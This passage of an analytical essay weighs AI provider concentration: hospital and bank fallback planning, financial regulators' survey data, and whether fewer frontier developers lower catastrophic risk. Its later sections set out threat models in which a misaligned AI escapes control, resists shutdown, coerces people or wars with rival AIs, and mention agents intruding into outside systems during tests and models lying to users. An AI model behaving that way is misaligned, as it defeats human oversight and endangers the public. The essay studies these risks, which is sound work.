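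The hospital's backup provider needs the same safeguards as its main one, which may include deleting data quickly, logging every request and keeping staff out of records they aren't authorized to see. Otherwise, an outage will become a privacy problem. Models also differ in which requests they refuse. When Fable returned in July, it had a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, so some customers may now get a different model's answer to a question that Fable used to handle.

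The last requirement is spare capacity, which a hospital can't check by testing alone. If two providers each serve half the country's hospitals and one goes down, the other must handle twice its usual load. With four equal providers, each remaining one must take on a third more. Each of n equal providers needs spare capacity of 1/(n − 1) of its normal load to cover the loss of one. A sector with many providers therefore needs fewer idle computers for the same protection. Without enough spare capacity, customers switching providers during an outage may overload the next one, spreading a failure that had a local cause.

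A hospital can pay its backup provider to reserve capacity, or decide in advance which tasks to drop. Draft letters can wait, but a summary for the emergency department may not be able to. Staff who can still read a chart and write a note themselves are another fallback, which works even when every provider is down.

### When one provider is enough

All this work costs money, and every extra provider is another place from which data can leak. Suppose a second provider would cut a hospital's downtime from 44 hours a year to 9. Vetting and testing it would cost £55,000 a year, and it would add a 1% yearly chance of a £5 million data breach, which averages £50,000 a year. The hospital would then pay an average of £105,000 a year to avoid 35 hours of downtime, which is worth it only if an hour without the tool costs more than £3,000. An emergency department might well lose that much, but an office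 that uses a chatbot to draft newsletters wouldn't.

A hospital with one provider can also put all its effort into supervising that provider. Its engineers can learn one system properly, negotiate better terms and keep an older model from the same company as a backup, which would have been enough for most Fable users in June. For a hospital short of such engineers, one carefully managed provider may be safer than two neglected ones. But a provider can lose all its models at once, through bankruptcy, a major hack or an order wider than the one in June, and supervision by the customer does little to prevent any of these.

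Government supervision can even cause an outage, as it did for Fable's users. An order to suspend a model does more damage when a sector has fewer providers, and officials may hesitate to suspend even a dangerous model if hospitals and banks can't work without it. Good fallbacks would make it easier for officials to give such orders and for developers to pause their own models for safety.

### What financial regulators know

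Banks and insurers had to plan for the loss of suppliers long before AI mattered to them, so financial regulators have some of the best data on how much firms depend on suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey British financial firms about their use of AI every two years. In 2024 they asked each firm to name its three main suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data. The three most-named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all model suppliers named, up from 18% in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

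That 44% is a share of supplier mentions, not of use or of firms. A bank that runs nearly everything on one model and a single experiment on another counts once for each supplier. Suppose 100 firms name three model suppliers each, and the top three suppliers get 132 of the 300 mentions, which is 44%. Every firm might use at least one of the top three, or 44 firms might use all three while the other 56 use none of them. If all three suppliers failed at once, the outage would affect all 100 firms in the first case and 44 in the second.

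The regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Top three model providers' share | 18% | 44% | 54% |
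| Top three cloud providers' share | over 73% | 73% | 79% |

The direction is probably right, but the size of the changes is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the questions and the mix of firms changed after 2024, when 118 firms replied. In 2026, 196 replied, but only 105 completed the full survey. The 2026 figures are shares of reported relationships with providers, and those for models cover only providers that firms reach through a programming interface.

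Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most important. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. However, while 80% of respondents used AI agents, only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and most agents only recommended actions to people. If the model goes down, a firm whose staff still make the decisions will mostly work more slowly.

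Regulators elsewhere know less. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, examined how authorities around the world track firms' dependence on AI suppliers. Its report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), found that these efforts were at an early stage. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that dependence on third parties was among the hardest things to track, because data were limited and suppliers were not transparent enough. The Financial Stability Board (2025) points to three separate vulnerabilities: criticality, or how much depends on a service; concentration, or how many firms rely on the same few suppliers; and substitutability, or how easily a firm could replace a service. A firm that sets up a good fallback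 improves only substitutability, because the firm and all its competitors may still depend heavily on the service.

### What the rules require and whom they leave out

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm buys technology for a critical or important function, it must consider whether the purchase would make it too dependent on one supplier. It must also have an exit plan, test it, and get the supplier to agree to continue the service during a transition period. European authorities directly oversee the technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system.

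Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set resilience standards for the services the supplier sells to financial firms, though each firm remains responsible for its own arrangements.

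The FCA added guidance on AI in October 2026, based on what it had seen when testing and supervising firms. It expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how concentrated their suppliers are, including whether they rely on a single model (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). Firms must also report significant AI failures and near-misses. The FCA's head told Parliament that month that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI. Members of Parliament had earlier accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, but its deputy governor rejected that description (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

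These rules don't cover hospitals unless a health regulator adopts similar ones, and they wouldn't have preserved a bank's access to Fable. DORA's transition period helps if a supplier decides to leave, as OpenAI planned to leave Cursor, but a contract cannot oblige an American company to ignore an order from its own government. The rules also don't cover everyone who uses AI for financial decisions. Legal 500 notes that in Britain, tools that give general information instead of individual recommendations are outside financial regulation, so the chatbot that an amateur investor consults need not have a backup. Even if a bank has two suppliers and a well-tested exit plan, both models can misjudge the same borrowers.

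Even within finance, rules that apply to each firm separately can miss the risk that firms' backup plans will fail when used at the same time. Suppose 50 banks use one model provider and each names the same rival as its backup. Each bank can pass its own test of switching providers, but if the first provider fails, all 50 will try to switch at once, and the backup might not have the capacity to serve them. A regulator could check for this by asking every bank to name its backup, then asking that provider how many of the banks it could serve at once.

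## The argument that one dangerous frontier model is enough

A hospital with a well-tested fallback can keep working when its AI provider goes down. The fallback won't protect its patients if somebody's model, perhaps one the hospital never bought, helps to start an uncontrollable epidemic or escapes human control. Some people who worry about such outcomes therefore want fewer frontier models, however many providers each hospital uses. Their argument needs five premises:

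1. Some frontier model could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. One such model is enough, even if all the others are safe.
3. Developers' chances of producing such a model are at least partly independent.
4. Having fewer developers would not make each remaining one much more dangerous.
5. The proposed policy would really reduce the number of dangerous models in the world.

If all five are true, the policy makes a catastrophe less likely. How much less depends on how risky each developer is. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, going from four developers to one lowers the total risk from 18.5% to 5%. If each has a 0.001% chance, the total risk falls from 0.004% to 0.001%, and the policy's other effects would probably matter more.

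### Drawing balls from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided black balls through luck rather than care.

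Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he couldn't have persuaded many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if the United States had closed all its physics departments, scientists elsewhere would have discovered the same method. Eventually people would have destroyed cities for money, for revenge or to see what would happen. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

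Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

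In 2024 a reader commenting on Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong applied the urn to AI developers. In this version, each AGI built is a ball, and it is either aligned, meaning that it pursues the ends its developers intended, or misaligned. More projects mean more draws, and so a greater chance that at least one AGI is misaligned. The commenter also believes that a misaligned AGI would do more harm than an aligned one would do good, so the good draws don't make up for the bad ones.

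This changes what a ball stands for. In Bostrom's urn, a ball is a technology that becomes available to everybody once someone discovers it, so two laboratories that discover the same technology have drawn the same ball. In the comment's urn, two laboratories can use much the same technology and still draw balls of different colours, because one trained its model more carefully or was luckier. Someone can accept Bostrom's hypothesis and still doubt that the number of AI developers matters much, since in his version a black ball will eventually come out if research continues, whoever does it.

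### Fewer developers or fewer draws

One developer can draw many times. If each new frontier model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk over five years depends on how many models there are:

| Arrangement | New models in five years | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, three models a year each | 60 | 5.8% |
| Four developers, one model a year each | 20 | 2.0% |
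| One developer, three models a year | 15 | 1.5% |
| One developer, twelve models a year | 60 | 5.8% |

Limiting four developers to one new model a year would have most of the benefit of closing three of them. Closing three would have no benefit if the remaining developer then built as many models as all four had. Forethought mentions a similar rule, under which several projects would continue but would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.

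The commenter would call very strict regulation a form of centralisation, because one body would decide who may train which models and how. One of the essay's two writers replied that they use the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The disagreement is partly about the word, but it matters in practice because a regulator can limit draws without giving one organisation sole control of the technology.

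The table treats all models as equally risky, which they aren't. A small update to a safe model probably adds much less risk than a new model trained by a new method. A more capable model may be more dangerous than its predecessors even if its developer takes the same care.

Drawing more slowly also just postpones a catastrophe if the balls never get safer. If each draw has a 1% chance of catastrophe, four draws a year produce a 33% chance within ten years, while one draw a year produces a 10% chance. But at one draw a year, the chance still reaches 33% after 40 years. A lasting improvement requires people either to stop drawing or to use the extra time to make later draws safer. The commenter wants developers to do the latter by inspecting each system carefully, using aligned ones for alignment research, and drawing again only when they are confident that the next system will be aligned.

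### The unilateralist's curse

The urn argument resembles the unilateralist's curse, another reason to worry about large groups. Suppose ten physicists each know how to make Bostrom's easy bomb, and any one of them can publish the method. Publishing would be a disaster, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the benefits outweigh the risks. One such mistake is enough, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is 65%, even though on average nine of the ten judge correctly.

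The commenter distinguishes the two problems. The curse arises because people disagree about whether an action is worth taking, so the more people there are, the more likely one of them is to be badly wrong. The urn problem would remain even if everyone's beliefs were accurate. Suppose four developers each know that their model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each decides that its benefits are worth that risk. None has misjudged its model, but the chance that at least one of the models causes a catastrophe is about 18.5%.

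The remedies therefore differ. Physicists could largely escape the curse by sharing their evidence and agreeing not to publish unless most of them approve. But developers who shared all their evidence about a 5% risk would still take that risk with each model. Both problems can occur together, since a developer that underestimates its model's risk is likely to release the model sooner.

### How bad the worst model could be

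Evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't necessarily support the premise that a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because Bostrom deliberately sets a lower bar. He defines civilisational devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over ten years. An epidemic that killed one person in six would qualify, but the survivors could rebuild, and it would count as existential only if they never recovered. Bostrom also mentions an existential version of the hypothesis, which is harder to establish. The argument for few developers depends on that version if irreversibility is the justification for the policy.

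The commenter concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard, but thinks a misaligned AI wouldn't need to, since it might gain control by threatening a small number of people, who care deeply about their own lives and their families. The commenter also argues that attack is easier than defence, pointing out that assassins have killed about 8% of American presidents and that terrorists often succeed. These examples show that a determined attacker can kill even a well-guarded person, but they are weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, since the country survived each assassination.

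How likely such a catastrophe is is a matter of judgement. Forethought's writers put the chance of one from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. That is still far too high to ignore, and their doubts about centralisation depend more on what a single project could do with its power than on any belief that the danger is negligible.

### An attacker picks the least guarded model

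A dangerous model can do harm when somebody misuses it. A terrorist group that wants help with a weapon can try several AI providers and keep whichever helps most, so it has no reason to choose one at random.

Suppose three models are capable enough to help, and their safeguards block 99.9%, 99% and 60% of harmful requests. A group makes ten attempts on each model, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

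| Models available | Chance that the group gets help |
|---|---|
| All three | 99.5% |
| All but the best guarded | 99.5% |
| All but the worst guarded | 10.5% |

Closing the least careful company, or making it improve its safeguards, removes most of the danger here, while closing the most careful one accomplishes nothing. A policy that reduces the number of developers without considering their safeguards could easily close the wrong ones.

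This also makes independence less important than it is for accidents, because the attackers' chances depend mainly on the weakest safeguard. If the three companies' safeguards have different weaknesses, the attackers can look for the easiest one to exploit. If all three share a weakness, closing two of the companies still leaves that weakness in the third.

The least guarded model is often likely to be one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't suspend it, since people already have copies.

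An open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the frontier if it is capable enough for a given attack. Strong safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public only until open models reach that level. If open models get there a year after closed ones, governments could use that year to stock vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders. After that, an attacker can use an open model whether there are two closed developers or ten. Reducing the number of closed developers protects against misuse for longer only if it also slows open developers down, or if open developers withhold dangerous models.

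Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considers an extreme version, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. If each of 1,000 groups had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 63%. Bergal thinks this situation is particularly likely if:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
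- progress depends more on software than on computing power;
- the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI needs little more than an extension of existing methods;
- organisations can't keep their software secret for long.

In 2020, when frontier models cost much less to train, Bergal observed that smaller teams were close behind the large organisations and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. The immense computing power that frontier training now requires keeps most groups out, but it would no longer do so if better methods made the same capabilities cheap.

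In Bergal's scenario, the risk depends on how many people can build a dangerous system, and they could far outnumber the companies that sell frontier models. A government that merged four companies into one would achieve little if the merged company's methods leaked. Bergal suggests a large effort on information security and secrecy instead. The essay also mentions a related case in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people against unsafe systems built soon afterwards.

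### A model that needs no attacker

The danger in loss of control comes from the model's own behaviour and doesn't require a malicious user, so even a company that sells only to hospitals and carefully checks its customers could cause a catastrophe. This could happen before the company has sold the model to anyone, because developers use and test their models before releasing them.

In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of outside organisations during tests. These incidents suggest that a model can be dangerous before a criminal gets hold of it, and that the risk of agents entering systems they shouldn't extends beyond one careless company. A hospital couldn't have prevented any of these incidents by changing its AI provider.

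But the three cases are not independent evidence about the models. Meta and Google both used Irregular as their testing partner, so a weakness in the test setup could have contributed to both of their cases. If it did, Meta and Google might reduce the risk more by improving their tests than by changing their models. Counting developers also wouldn't reveal a shared testing company as a possible common cause.

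The incidents were also far from an irreversible catastrophe, since the organisations could recover. To escape human control, a system might need to break into an organisation's computers, but it would also have to keep operating after people noticed and prevent them from shutting it down. Nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from these cases, partly because that would require knowing how many similar tests ended without an intrusion and how often an intrusion would lead to something worse.

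### Whether one good developer can save the rest

The premise that one dangerous model is enough holds only if no other developer's success prevents or undoes the harm. In reply to the urn comment, one of Forethought's writers suggested that a single responsible laboratory might make the others safer too. It could find an alignment method that works for much more capable systems and share it. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power, which would make every other laboratory more careful. Or it could show that safe practices are commercially viable, which would leave its competitors no excuse for not adopting them.

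Suppose each developer has an independent 40% chance of finding a method that makes its systems safe.

| | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finds a safe method | 40% | 92% |
| All of them find one | 40% | 1% |

Five developers are much safer than one if the first to succeed shares its method in time and the others adopt it, but much more dangerous if nobody shares and a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. Even readers who accept every number in the table need to judge how well knowledge spreads before they can say which is better.

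The commenter doubted that it would spread. Companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors, and most of the safety research they had been publishing wasn't the kind that improves products. The commenter estimated that a shared method of alignment, if it happened, would have about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, compared with about 30% for the experimental evidence and 20% for better practices. Even convincing evidence might only lead a government to stop the other companies, which the commenter would again count as centralisation.

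Customers might reward a safe developer because they benefit from an AI that does what they want, but the commenter later became more doubtful about this too. Several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and many people, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. A very capable misaligned model might also behave well in everyday use, so customers would have no reason to complain. The essay's writer agreed that events had slightly weakened the case for consumer pressure, but still expected customers to care if laboratories caught such models carrying out harmful plans.

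The same writer thinks that, at current capability levels and for the next few years, one good developer helps more than one bad one harms, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. Until then, a laboratory can learn from a competitor's failure, but after that, a single failure might leave no one to learn from it. Other AI systems might also be able to restrain a dangerous one, though this is disputed.

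### If every developer makes the same mistake

Extra developers add little risk if all would fail for the same reason, for example because current training methods inevitably produce misaligned systems once models become capable enough.

Someone unsure about this can combine the two possibilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared methods are so flawed that any developer using them will cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing one through its own mistakes. With one developer, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 21.6%. With four, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.98⁴) = 26.2%.

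Removing three developers lowers the risk by 4.6 percentage points. That would be a large benefit if the catastrophe were extinction, but most of the danger would remain. Research that halved the chance of a fatal flaw in the shared methods would lower the risk with four developers by about 9.2 points, about twice as much. People who are very pessimistic about alignment therefore have less reason than they might think to focus on the number of developers.

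The correlations between models' exam errors don't establish how large the shared part is. The premise requires only some independence, which is very plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on how much independence there is.

Another reader of Forethought's essay gave a reason why even independent risks might not accumulate as developers are added. If the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is small, the number of projects close to AGI may hardly matter, because the quality of the first one to succeed will determine the outcome. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of building a catastrophic system and a fourth has a 9% chance. If any of the four can cause a catastrophe at any time, the total risk is 11.7%. If only the first to succeed matters, and each is equally likely to be first, the risk is 3%. In that case, shutting down the dangerous developer would lower the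 risk to 1%, but shutting down one of the careful ones would raise it to 3.7%, because the dangerous developer would then be more likely to come first.

### What happens to the models that remain

The argument also assumes that the remaining developers don't become much riskier when others close. Competition could change how careful they are, but even if it didn't, their models would gain the users of the models that disappeared.

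When many systems run on one model, they all share its flaws. Whether this makes an irreversible catastrophe more likely depends on how widely a misaligned model has to be used before it can cause one. Suppose each model has an independent 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a country can either run all its critical systems on one model or split them equally among four.

| What a catastrophe requires | One model | Four models |
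|---|---|---|
| One misaligned model, however little used | 1% | 3.9% |
| Misaligned models in more than half of critical systems | 1% | 0.0004% |

If a misaligned model could do irreparable harm from a single data centre, having four models would be almost four times as dangerous as having one. If it would first have to control most of the power stations, banks and ministries, at least three of the four would have to be misaligned, and having four models would be far safer. Some of this advantage would disappear if the models shared a flaw. If half of each model's 1% risk of being misaligned came from a common cause, the chance that at least three were misaligned would rise from 0.0004% to about 0.5%, which is still half the risk from a single model.

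People who imagine an AI engineering a disease usually have the first case in mind, while those who imagine society gradually handing its decisions to AI usually have the second. The two groups could agree on how often models are misaligned and still want opposite policies.

The remaining developer might also build more capable models. Forethought notes that merging Western projects would combine their computing power, which could speed up progress, though bureaucracy could slow it down. A merged project might therefore be safer than its predecessors at any given level of capability, but reach dangerous capabilities earlier. For this reason, it would be fairer to compare the safety of one project and four when each arrangement's models first become capable of causing a catastrophe, rather than on the same date.

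### Dropping a provider does not remove its model

Even if fewer dangerous models would make the world safer, a particular policy may not reduce their number. A hospital that stops buying from a developer protects its own data and decisions from that developer's mistakes, but the model still exists and other customers can still use it. Unless losing the hospital's money significantly affects whether the developer can build its next model, the chance of a global catastrophe stays the same. So the urn argument gives a hospital almost no reason to use one provider instead of three.

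Governments have more influence, but their policies can also fail to reduce the risk. When the United States suspended Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, Anthropic claimed that every other model it tested could write the code that had alarmed officials. If so, the suspension hardly affected what an attacker could do.

Closing a developer also leaves its customers, skilled staff and investors looking for another project. Forethought points out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second company can still make a profit. Other companies would therefore have a reason to enter the market unless the law kept them out. Suppose a government closes one of four equally risky developers, and there is a 60% chance that another with the same risk replaces it. On average, the closure then removes only 40% of that developer's risk. If the replacement would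 be twice as risky, perhaps because it would operate in a country with weaker rules, the closure slightly increases the total risk.

The policy that Forethought examines covers only Western developers, which in practice means American ones, so a Chinese developer would continue to train frontier models, any of which might be dangerous. A merger might not even reduce the number of separate chances that an American model turns out to be dangerous, because teams inside one organisation could compete with each other and train their models differently.

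Forethought also describes a compromise in which one project pre-trains and safety-tests models, then lets several companies adapt and sell them. If the danger comes from pre-training, one carefully inspected model could replace many. But if further training could make a safe model dangerous, each company that trained it further would add a separate risk.

### Why the argument does not stop at a few

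If every developer adds to the risk of extinction, the urn argument favours having no developers at all, and gives no reason to stop at three or one. In the example with a possible flaw in the shared methods, going from four developers to one lowers the risk from 26.2% to 21.6%, while going from one to none removes the remaining 21.6%. Someone who accepts these numbers and would close three laboratories to avoid 4.6 percentage points of risk has even more reason to close the last one, unless that laboratory brings very large benefits.

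To support "a few", the urn argument would have to weigh the risks against those benefits, which it doesn't do. Suppose the first developer brings benefits worth 10, a second adds 2 and a third adds 0.5, while each developer adds a risk worth 1. Two developers are best, because the third adds more risk than benefit. If each added a risk worth 15, the best number would be zero.

Bostrom suggests that governments could leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. That is sensible because the service is valuable and inspectors can check what a few companies make. The case for a few closely supervised frontier models likewise requires that the models are worth having and that supervision lowers the risk of each one enough. If nobody can yet tell whether a very capable model is aligned, the commenter's advice not to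 draw again without confidence implies that everyone should pause, including the most careful laboratory.

However, one country can't choose zero for the whole world. If foreign developers would carry on, a government might reasonably keep its own laboratory to understand the technology or work on making it safer. This is also a reason for "a few", and it doesn't depend on the urn argument. In a later exchange with the commenter, the writer from Forethought still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

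## Whether rival AI systems would contain a dangerous one

One dangerous frontier model is enough for a catastrophe only if nothing stops it. If other companies have models of similar ability, those models might notice its behavior, warn people, repair the weaknesses it is trying to exploit and help to shut it down. Several systems would then have to fail before a catastrophe happened, just as most voters have to be wrong before a majority vote goes wrong. The rivals wouldn't all need to be aligned, because a system that pursues only its own goals may still resist another that threatens them.

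Having many developers would reduce the risk only if rivals stopped dangerous systems very often. If each developer has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous system, going from one developer to four raises the risk from 1% to 3.9%. Rivals would then have to stop about three out of four dangerous systems to bring it back to 1%. With ten developers, they would have to stop about nine out of ten.

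Containment needs at least five conditions:

- some rival is about as capable as the dangerous system;
- the rival has time to react;
- defending is at least as easy as attacking;
- the rival has a reason to resist;
- the rival doesn't join the dangerous system instead.

If each condition held independently 80% of the time, all five would hold only 33% of the time. For all five to hold 75% of the time, each would have to hold about 94% of the time. The conditions probably aren't independent, since a rival nearly as capable will usually need less time to catch up. That makes containment more likely than these figures, but anyone who relies on containment still has to be fairly optimistic about every condition.

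### Who is ready first

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine competition among several AGIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. They call the outcome unipolar if one system defeats all the others and multipolar if several survive.

Their simplest model has two systems. The leader starts preparing an attack that would permanently disable the other as soon as it can. The laggard reaches the same stage later and starts preparing a defence. If the lag is L, the attack takes time A to prepare and the defence takes time D, the leader wins when

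A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. A rival that is 15 days behind finishes its defence on day 25 and survives. One that is 25 days behind finishes on day 35, five days too late. If the lag is more than 30 days, even an instant defence fails.

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use probabilities instead. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. But if the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with an uncertainty of a few days, the chance is only about 0.3%. The formula can therefore give almost any probability, depending on the durations assumed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that the lag would be longer than the attack time, and also that defence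 would take longer than attack, either of which would let the leader win.

More developers would shorten the lag between the most advanced developer and its nearest rival by filling the gap between them. If the most and least advanced of five developers are a year apart and the others are evenly spaced between them, the leader is three months ahead of the next. Having more developers wouldn't help if one made a sudden jump that left the others far behind.

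Safety work could also put a less safe system in the lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the "alignment tax", the idea that making a system safe may make it less capable. A careful developer that spends two extra months on testing also finishes two months later, and a careless rival could use that time to get ahead. But if an aligned system comes first, its head start may help it contain dangerous systems that appear later.

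### Finding flaws and fixing them

Whether defence takes longer than attack depends partly on how much both sides invest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite computer security research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as both invest more.

Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other, and the attacker gets in if it finds even one flaw that the defender missed.

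| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |

In this example, better AI on both sides helps the attacker until the defender can find nearly every vulnerability. A world with several equally capable systems could therefore be most dangerous before those systems become very good at security.

Better software design can help too. The Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, in its essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. seL4 lets each part of a program reach only what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest. Engineers have proved mathematically that this separation works, and autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood a hacking challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

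An engineered disease is much harder to defend against than a cyberattack. A rival AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions while the disease spread. The argument that rival systems would contain a dangerous model is therefore stronger for a model that attacks computers than for one that helps someone release a virus.

### What a rival would be protecting

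In a fuller version of their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each system choose the action with the highest expected value for its own goals. They find that a system in danger of attack should almost always prepare a defence, because permanent defeat would end its chances of achieving those goals.

The leader's choice depends on what happens if its attack fails. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 50. If a failed attack would be worth 40 to it, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in six. If others would retaliate or stop trading with it, making failure worth −100, it should attack only when the chance of success is above three in four.

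Having more systems discourages attacks in two ways. The leading system must defeat every rival to be safe from all of them, and it faces more possible attackers. If it has an independent 80% chance of beating each rival, it would beat all four of four rivals only 41% of the time. The protection from having more rivals would mostly vanish if the four used the same software, since a method that worked against one would probably work against them all. Attacks also become less attractive if no system knows whether it is ahead, because a system that wrongly believes it is the leader may attack too late and lose.

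However, a system that survives hasn't necessarily protected anyone else. These models cover only attacks on other AI systems, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say a conflict between AI and humanity would need a different model, closer to conventional war. A self-interested AI would want to keep its data centre running and might help people if it needed them to repair the power supply. Once robots could do the repairs, it would have little reason to care whether a rival started an epidemic.

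An aligned system would therefore have a much more reliable motive to resist, because it would want to protect people even when it wasn't in danger itself. A system built to always follow its company's instructions would help only if the company told it to intervene, and the company might prefer to protect its own customers and leave the rest to the police.

### If one system in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems to one because of a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, the chance that it is aligned is about 10%. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be aligned and can act on people's behalf. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do in international politics.

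The argument relies on there being many systems. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned and there are only four, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The argument also relies on the systems being independent. If every developer used the same training method, and that method had a 10% chance of producing aligned systems, either all the systems would be aligned or none would, and adding more wouldn't improve the chance of getting at least one aligned system.

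The result also depends on the 10% figure. If each system had a 90% chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably be safe, while a population of ten would include at least one misaligned system 65% of the time. Whether the population would be worse depends on how well its aligned systems could contain the misaligned ones. The thought experiment's case for many systems is therefore strongest for someone who is pessimistic about alignment but optimistic about containment. Someone who is pessimistic about both should expect a bad result with one system or many, and would do better to argue against building such systems.

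Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their preference for many systems doesn't settle how many developers there should be. More projects would make a multipolar outcome more likely, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AGI, and harder to find and disable such systems before they do harm. More varied systems might also be harder to align, because a method that worked on one might not work on another. They conclude that increasing the number of AGI projects may not make people safer overall.

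### When AI systems fight each other

Resistance can itself be dangerous, because two AI systems fighting for control could wreck the power grids, communications and factories that people depend on, even if neither had the goal of hurting anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of such a war, and say that their preference for many systems depends on lasting conflict being rare.

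How unlikely a lasting war between AI systems must be for many systems to be the better choice depends on how safe a single system would be. Suppose people would have a 60% chance of surviving in a peaceful world of many systems, but wouldn't survive such a war. If a single system had a 10% chance of being safe, many systems would be better as long as the chance of war was below 83%. If a single system had a 50% chance of being safe, the chance of war would have to be below 17%.

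The AI systems could avoid a war by making a deal, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that they would. Each would have reasons to lie about its strength, and the leading system could accept concessions and then attack anyway. Peace among people is also an imperfect guide to how AI systems would behave. People with opposed values often tolerate each other partly because they need each other's work, but an AI system that could run its own mines, factories and power stations would need others less.

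*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists several dangers of a world with many powerful systems. Many groups could get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, there might always be some system attempting a takeover, and participants could get stuck in situations where each follows its own interest and all of them lose. But the essay argues that the dangers of a single system have received too little attention. One organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily. Keeping all the most advanced technology in one place would also attract thieves and extortionists. Countries that expected one project to win control of the world might attack it first, so a policy of allowing only one project could start a war.

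The essay doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are, so it can't show which world is safer. It claims only that a world of many systems may be the lesser evil and deserves more study. It also suggests building many AI services that each do one kind of task, instead of a few systems that can do everything. Each service would probably be less dangerous, but the services might be too limited to stop a general system that somebody else had built.

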